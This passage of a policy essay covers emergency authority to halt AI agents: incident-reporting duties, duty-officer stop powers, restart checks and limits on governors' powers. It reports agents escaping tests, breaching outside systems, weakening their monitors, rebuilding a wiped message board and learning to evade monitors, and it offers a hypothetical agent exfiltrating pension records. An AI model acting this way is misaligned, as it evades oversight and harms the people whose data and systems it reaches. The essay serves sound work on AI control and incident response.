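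The option to file an incomplete first report addresses a company's strongest reason for delay, that it doesn't yet know what happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning first among the purposes of the reporting duty, and a rough report on the second day serves that purpose better than a polished one on the fifteenth. The Code of Practice then requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report when it learns more.

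Lawyers may still resist, because a hasty report can contain mistakes that somebody later quotes in court. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Code of Practice addresses this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That should help with regulators, but a victim might still be able to use the facts in a lawsuit.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger without their managers' approval. A developer may not punish staff who work on critical safety risks for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

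All four duties are to inform public authorities, and none requires a developer to warn an organisation that its agent has broken into. They would not have made OpenAI email Services Australia sooner about the Medicare portal, although a regulator that received a report could have passed it on. The SB 53 duty probably would not have applied, because it covers critical safety incidents, which involve things like death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

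The EU's 2026 amendments reduce the number of authorities that some companies must report to. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it generally reports serious incidents involving that system to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the member state where the company or its representative is based. Otherwise, a company with users in 20 countries could have to write to several authorities while still trying to contain the incident.

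### Who has the authority to stop a system?

None of the exceptions above gives a night-shift engineer permission to halt a model. The closest provisions in the AI Act are two ordinary requirements. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that made its overseer telephone a director before pressing the button would struggle to show that she had that authority.

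This amounts to advance authorisation, and it would help with containment more than Article 46. But it hasn't taken effect yet, and it applies to high-risk systems in use, so it wouldn't cover an agent that escapes during a developer's own tests, as OpenAI's did.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The developer must follow that framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. RAISE will also require large developers to publish and implement a framework. If a company's framework gives on-call staff the power to stop a model, a manager who takes that power away during an incident could put the company in breach of the law.

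The same duty could slow a response if the company writes its framework badly. Suppose the framework requires a safety committee to approve any shutdown, and an engineer stops a dangerous agent at 3 am without asking. She was right to stop it, but the company has now broken a framework that the law requires it to follow. The company can avoid this by writing an emergency exception into the framework. SB 53 lets it change the framework without state approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

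## What safeguards does an emergency exception need?

An emergency exception can fail because nobody dares to use it, or because people use it when there is no emergency. Safeguards against the second failure can easily cause the first. If an engineer must fill in six forms before stopping an agent, the exception is just another approval rule. Most checks should therefore come after she acts, with only a few short conditions beforehand.

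### Who may act, and when

The exception needs a trigger that someone else can check later, or people could call any inconvenience an emergency. "An agent has contacted an address outside its permitted list" is a good trigger because it can be checked against the network log, whereas reasonable people could disagree about whether "an unacceptable risk has arisen." As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?*, stock exchanges fix in advance the price level at which they stop trading, so nobody has to choose it during a panic.

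A precise trigger will not cover events that nobody foresaw, so the rule also needs a general clause for imminent grave harm. Reviewers can examine any use of that clause more closely.

Some triggers can work without a human decision. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers write a control policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, and build software to enforce it automatically. When an incident occurs, the developer should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents, according to National Law Review. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should also cover monitors that fail or that someone has tampered with. A monitor failure is a good trigger because it is easy to verify and nobody has to guess what the agent is trying to do. But if the monitor crashes every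 week, the rule will stop a lot of harmless work.

The agencies also want developers to score incidents by severity, but they list severity scores as a subject for future work. For now, each developer has to decide which events justify pausing one agent and which justify pausing all of them.

The rule needs a decision-maker whom colleagues can reach for decisions that software can't make. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an identifiable person, rather than a committee or job title, to own each consequential decision. That is hard to apply literally to shift work. A workable version gives the power to "the duty officer", publishes a rota naming the officer for every hour, and passes the power to a deputy if the officer doesn't answer within ten minutes. The company then has to pay and train people to be on call, and accept that more people could order a halt by mistake.

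The officer also needs a working stop mechanism. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they can no longer reach any system. The drill should involve agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

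A drill may also interrupt the service if it tests the whole system, but a smaller drill can miss problems. Matthew Rogers, an industrial control specialist at CISA, warned operators of critical infrastructure that small tests can look fine until they test the whole system, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*.

### How far, and for how long

Limiting an exception to what is strictly necessary stops people from using an emergency to do things they already wanted to do. The *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001), a template for American state laws, lets a governor suspend procedural rules, including purchasing rules, only "to the extent that strict compliance" would prevent, hinder or delay necessary action, or increase the threat to health. A company could adapt this wording to let the duty officer skip a step "only to the extent that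 completing it first would delay containment". The officer could then skip a director's signature that takes six hours, but not a two-minute log entry.

A cautious officer may read the limit too strictly and leave a second copy of a dangerous agent running, so the rule should expressly let her pause similar agents. But Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend its whole system unnecessarily.

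Preparation helps prevent both mistakes. In slides for NIST's May workshop, Saul (2026) advises companies to draw up a containment decision tree before any incident, showing what staff can isolate without breaking the live service and the consequences of doing nothing.

Automatic expiry keeps a temporary measure from becoming permanent, as California's open-ended suspension of Cruise did in practice. The officer's authority to halt a system should expire after 72 hours. The decision should then pass to a named executive, and the system should stay off until she decides. If the halt itself expired, a dangerous agent could start up again because a committee had failed to meet.

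A government order against a company should lapse on a set date unless officials renew it with fresh evidence. Otherwise, they could keep a lawful product off the market by doing nothing. An urgent contract should also end on a set date. The drawback is that either deadline may fall in the middle of an investigation or a second attack.

### Records, notice and publication

Without a record made at the time, reviewers have to rely on memory, and people remember their own decisions favorably. The record can be short, but it needs to include the time, the trigger, what the officer stopped and what she didn't yet know. Writing it takes a few minutes, and software can fill in much of it.

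Under the October practices, developers should preserve much more evidence about the agent: its weights, intermediate checkpoints and environment, along with network logs and any actions that the controls rejected. The logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did and how it reasoned. Humans should verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's family should cross-check them, presumably because a related model could share the agent's faults.

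A TechRadar contributor says investigators should verify an agent's account of itself against the logs of the systems it acted on. This is sound advice because agents have weakened their own monitors before. Keeping all these logs is expensive and can conflict with privacy rules and data-deletion schedules. National Law Review contributors advise companies to resolve those conflicts before an incident.

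Prompt notice to an outside body keeps a company from investigating itself for months while the victims know nothing. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar's contributor. Under the October practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the responders for those affected.

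A good rule would also set a deadline, such as 24 hours, for a first report that may be incomplete. The drawbacks are that some first reports will be wrong and that writing them takes people away from the response. Somebody other than the duty officer should write the report.

Publication lets outsiders see how often an organisation uses the exception. The agencies recommend sharing details with the public as early as feasible, "where appropriate", a qualifier that a reluctant company could use to justify sharing very little. A firmer rule would require a short account within 30 days and let the company withhold technical details that would help an attacker. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest disclosing that a decision record exists even when its contents must stay secret.

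### Review and restart

Retrospective approval corrects bad decisions only if the reviewer can reverse them. During the pandemic, the British Treasury refused to approve purchases after the health department had already bought the goods. The rule should therefore set a deadline for the review and let the reviewer confirm, narrow or reverse the action. The reviewer should not answer to the officer or to the team that owns the product.

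Some actions can't be reversed. An engineer can restart a model in hours or days but can't recover a deleted log. The exception should not cover deletion, or should at least require a second person to agree to it. The main difficulty with review is finding people who understand the system and had no part in the decision, especially in a small company.

Full approval before restart protects against a repair that only looks complete. National Law Review summarises the checks that the agencies recommend. Before restarting, a developer should:

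- rebuild the system from verified copies of the model, its software and its settings
- patch or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work
- verify that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did
- write down the decision and the remaining risk that the company accepts.

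An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why the replay matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a UN-mandated scientific panel, report that OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service and wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the restart. A replay might have shown that the rebuilt service still let them do this. It would be less likely to reveal a new route, which an agent may try when its first one is blocked.

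The practices also include "training-safe recovery": after an incident during training, the developer must avoid reinforcing the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect later. For example, if training penalises an agent only when the monitor catches it, the agent could learn to avoid the monitor and keep misbehaving.

These checks could keep expensive computers idle for days, so managers will be tempted to shorten them. No outsider has to agree that the remaining risk is acceptable. All the practices are voluntary, but contributors to the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If they are right, a company that skips the checks may have to explain why in court.

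The practices are written mainly for training and testing, though they may also apply to deployed agents. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering adding a part on misuse and malfunctions to its main incident-response guide.

### Limits on governors

A company's halt mostly affects its own systems and customers, but a governor's emergency powers can affect anyone in the state. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, warned that fear of AI could lead officials to invoke such powers before any emergency occurs. Many state laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many of these laws let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property after declaring an emergency.

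Cato wants states to set limits on emergency powers now. A governor would need objective, verifiable findings to declare an emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. A developer's internal warning would not be enough. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones.

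As an example of the first limit, Cato quotes a requirement that the governor consult the public health authority before declaring an emergency. Cato calls the source the Model State Emergency Powers Act, but the quoted words appear in the *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*. The next sentence of that act lets the governor skip the consultation if the situation calls for "prompt and timely action", so the requirement would do little to restrain a governor in a fast emergency.

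The model act's expiry rule is also weak. A declaration ends after 30 days, but the governor can renew it repeatedly, and the legislature can't end it until 60 days have passed.

States tightened limits on governors' emergency powers after COVID-19. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. *Addressing State Emergency and Disaster Authorities* (2021), from NEMA, the association of state emergency managers, reports that more than 30 states and territories had bills that year to limit governors' powers. *Legislative Oversight of Emergency Executive Powers*, a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, lists an older kind of limit in Alaska, for emergencies that result from an attack.

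The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model laws, has proposed two different time limits. Its *Statement of Principles to Inform Emergency Management Acts* would allow 30 to 45 days, while its model wording for orders that restrict constitutional rights suggests seven (ALEC).

| Rule | When the legislature must get involved | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ALEC model wording | 7 days, for statewide orders restricting constitutional rights | Proposal |
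| Cato Institute | 14 days, as an example | Proposal |
| Pennsylvania | 21 days | In force since 2021 |
| Kentucky | 30 days | In force |
| Alaska | 30 days, for emergencies caused by an attack | In force |
| ALEC principles | 30 to 45 days | Proposal |
| *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* | Never, though it may end the emergency after 60 days | Template from 2001 |

After COVID-19, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, proposed a public health act. Diller (2024) argues in *Governors Slightly More Bound?* that the act would still let governors rule indefinitely during a declared emergency, with few restrictions.

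Strict time limits can disrupt an emergency response. Kentucky's legislature is part-time, so the governor's 30 days of emergency authority can run out while it is out of session. Unless legislators return and vote to extend that authority, the state's disaster response and federal aid could stall.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of human control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. They want developers to write escalation protocols, train staff to use them and prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system. They also say governments should consider mandatory incident reports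 and give developers' employees safe channels for raising concerns.

Cato and RAND agree that somebody should define the trigger in advance. They differ more on how the government should act on an early warning. The developer's employees are the most likely to see a loss of control first, and Cato doesn't want their warning to be enough by itself. Cato says its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours. That claim is hard to reconcile with a requirement for independent findings, which can take time. California's regulators took 22 days to suspend Cruise when investigating a single crash.

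A two-stage rule could meet both concerns. A governor could issue a narrow 72-hour order based on a developer's warning or other preliminary evidence, but would need an independent finding to renew it. Courts could also review the order. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Emergency Power Limitation Act* (2020), a model law from a libertarian legal group, would require narrowly tailored orders and let people challenge them quickly in court. Even 14 days is long for AI products, since the federal controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days.

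Neither side has measured how its proposals would affect response times. Cato relies mostly on what governors did during the pandemic. RAND wrote before the 2026 incidents, which make RAND's worry about late detection look better founded.

### Can people abuse the exception?

Emergency exceptions sometimes become routine, as critics say. This happened with emergency software changes at some British financial firms and with urgent contracts that GAO found had run too long, so someone should count how often the exceptions are used.

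The NRC's separate rule for guards in severe weather is a good model for handling repeated uses of an emergency exception. An AI company could similarly require managers to either fix the cause or write an ordinary rule for it after three uses for the same reason in a year.

A company might also claim urgency to release a product, by calling a new model a safety fix. None of the incidents described here shows an AI company doing this, and a company with a fast release process may not need to. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent out non-urgent changes without claiming an emergency. Limiting the exception to stops and rollbacks would still protect against this misuse and add little burden.

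A more realistic worry is that companies will avoid scrutiny. National Law Review's contributors note that the October practices don't mention legal privilege, which lets a client keep certain communications with its lawyers confidential. To preserve that privilege, they advise companies to run investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is ordinary legal advice, but following it could hide the explanation an outside reviewer most needs. The rule can require any company that uses the exception to hand over its logs and its record of who decided what, whatever its lawyers later write about them.

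Officials and engineers may also wait because they fear blame, though there is little direct evidence of this in AI incidents. Nobody stopped the system in most of the incidents that Perez collected, but people may not have noticed the problem or may have had no way to stop the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the protection that Toyota gives its factory workers, any of whom can pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished.

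They also want reviewers to judge the decision, not its outcome. A reviewer would ask whether people disclosed the evidence, admitted their uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A surgeon judged only by her death rate can lower it by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, if reviewers examine only the halts, a duty officer will learn that doing nothing is safer. Reviewers should also examine severe alerts that nobody acted on, such as OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

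The cost of a false alarm depends mainly on what the halt interrupts. Suppose a real incident in a research lab would do $5 million of damage, a prompt halt would prevent all of it, and a needless halt wastes $40,000 of computing time. The company could then afford up to 125 needless halts for each real incident. If the halt instead cuts off a product that hospitals use, and each needless halt costs $1 million, the company could afford only five. A company should therefore set a lower threshold for halting experiments than for halting products.

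### Two model rules

The two rules below are illustrations, and nobody has adopted them. The first is for a developer.

**Illustration 1: halting a model without sign-off**

1. The duty officer may halt any model or agent if it breaks a listed limit, if its monitor fails, or if she cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If she doesn't answer within ten minutes, her deputy has the same power.
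2. She stops no more than containment requires, but may include similar agents. She deletes nothing.
3. She records the time, the trigger and her reasons within an hour. A colleague sends a first report to a named outside body within 24 hours, and warns affected parties as soon as the company identifies them.
4. A reviewer from outside the product team confirms or narrows the halt, or orders its reversal under clause 5, within 72 hours. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the chief executive decides, and the system stays off until then.
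5. The system restarts when a named executive has approved the full restart checks in writing. If two people from different teams document a harmless cause for the alert, they may restart it without those checks.
6. The company publishes an account within 30 days and punishes nobody for a halt made in good faith.

The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's pause rule. The second illustration is for a public agency, which would have to adapt it to its country's purchasing law.

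**Illustration 2: hiring investigators by direct award**

1. The contracting officer, or her deputy, may hire investigators without a tender if she has evidence that an AI system has entered, altered or copied the agency's data without permission, and no existing contract can supply a team within 48 hours.
2. She approaches three firms if time allows. Each declares its ties to the AI companies involved, and she records who suggested it.
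3. The contract covers only containment, evidence and the cause. It lasts at most 30 days, nobody may extend it, and the agency may end it on a day's notice and pay only for the work done.
4. She writes down her reasons on the day of the award and sends them to the audit office within two working days. The audit office may cancel the rest of the contract.
5. The agency opens a competition for any further work within five days.
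6. It publishes the supplier, the price and the reasons within 30 days.

The condition about existing contracts requires the officer to look for one before using the exception. An American agency, for example, might be able to order tools and services through purchase agreements CISA has already set up (CISA's *Situational Awareness and Incident Response*).

### One alert, two explanations

In a hypothetical case, a developer supplies a pensions agency with an AI agent that answers letters. At 9 pm on a Friday, a monitor raises a severe alert because the agent is copying pension records to an unfamiliar server at 80,000 an hour. The duty officer phones the agency and gets no answer. At 9:30 she halts the agent for this customer only and leaves its memory intact.

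Suppose first that the alert is genuine. The agent was trying to clear a backlog, so it opened an account with an outside cloud company and began moving the records there. By 9:30 it had copied 40,000 records. If the officer had needed a director's signature and couldn't get it until 7 the next morning, the agent would have copied 800,000.

On Saturday the agency's contracting officer finds no suitable existing contract and phones three forensic firms. One discloses that it audits the developer, so she hires one of the other two, whose team starts on Sunday. On day 20 the investigators discover that the agent also used a stolen password at a second agency, and they expect to need three more weeks.

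Here the second rule can leave five days with nobody investigating. The contract ends on day 30, but if the agency opens a competition on day 5 and it takes 30 days, like the accelerated European tender described earlier, a new team can't start until day 35. The agency should therefore open the competition on the day it awards the original contract, before it knows whether it will need more work.

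Now suppose the alert is false. The agency's database team had ordered the agent to copy the records to a new backup server and told nobody. The duty officer has the same information as before, so she makes the same decision, and the agency hires the same investigators. They find the explanation on Monday, their second day. The agency pays them $30,000, ends the contract, and cancels any competition it has opened.

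The letters are delayed by a weekend, and the developer has to correct the report it sent to the outside body. Two people document the harmless cause and restart the agent on Monday afternoon. Without the second half of clause 5, the developer would have had to rebuild the system and replay an incident that never happened. This shortcut is the riskiest part of the rule, because tired staff may accept the first innocent explanation they find. They should have to identify who ordered the copy and confirm the order with that person.

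The reviewer should approve the halt in both versions, since the officer knew the same facts in each. The officer also limited the harm from a mistaken halt by stopping only one customer's agent. The agency could prevent a repeat by giving the developer a list of planned transfers and a phone number that someone answers at night.
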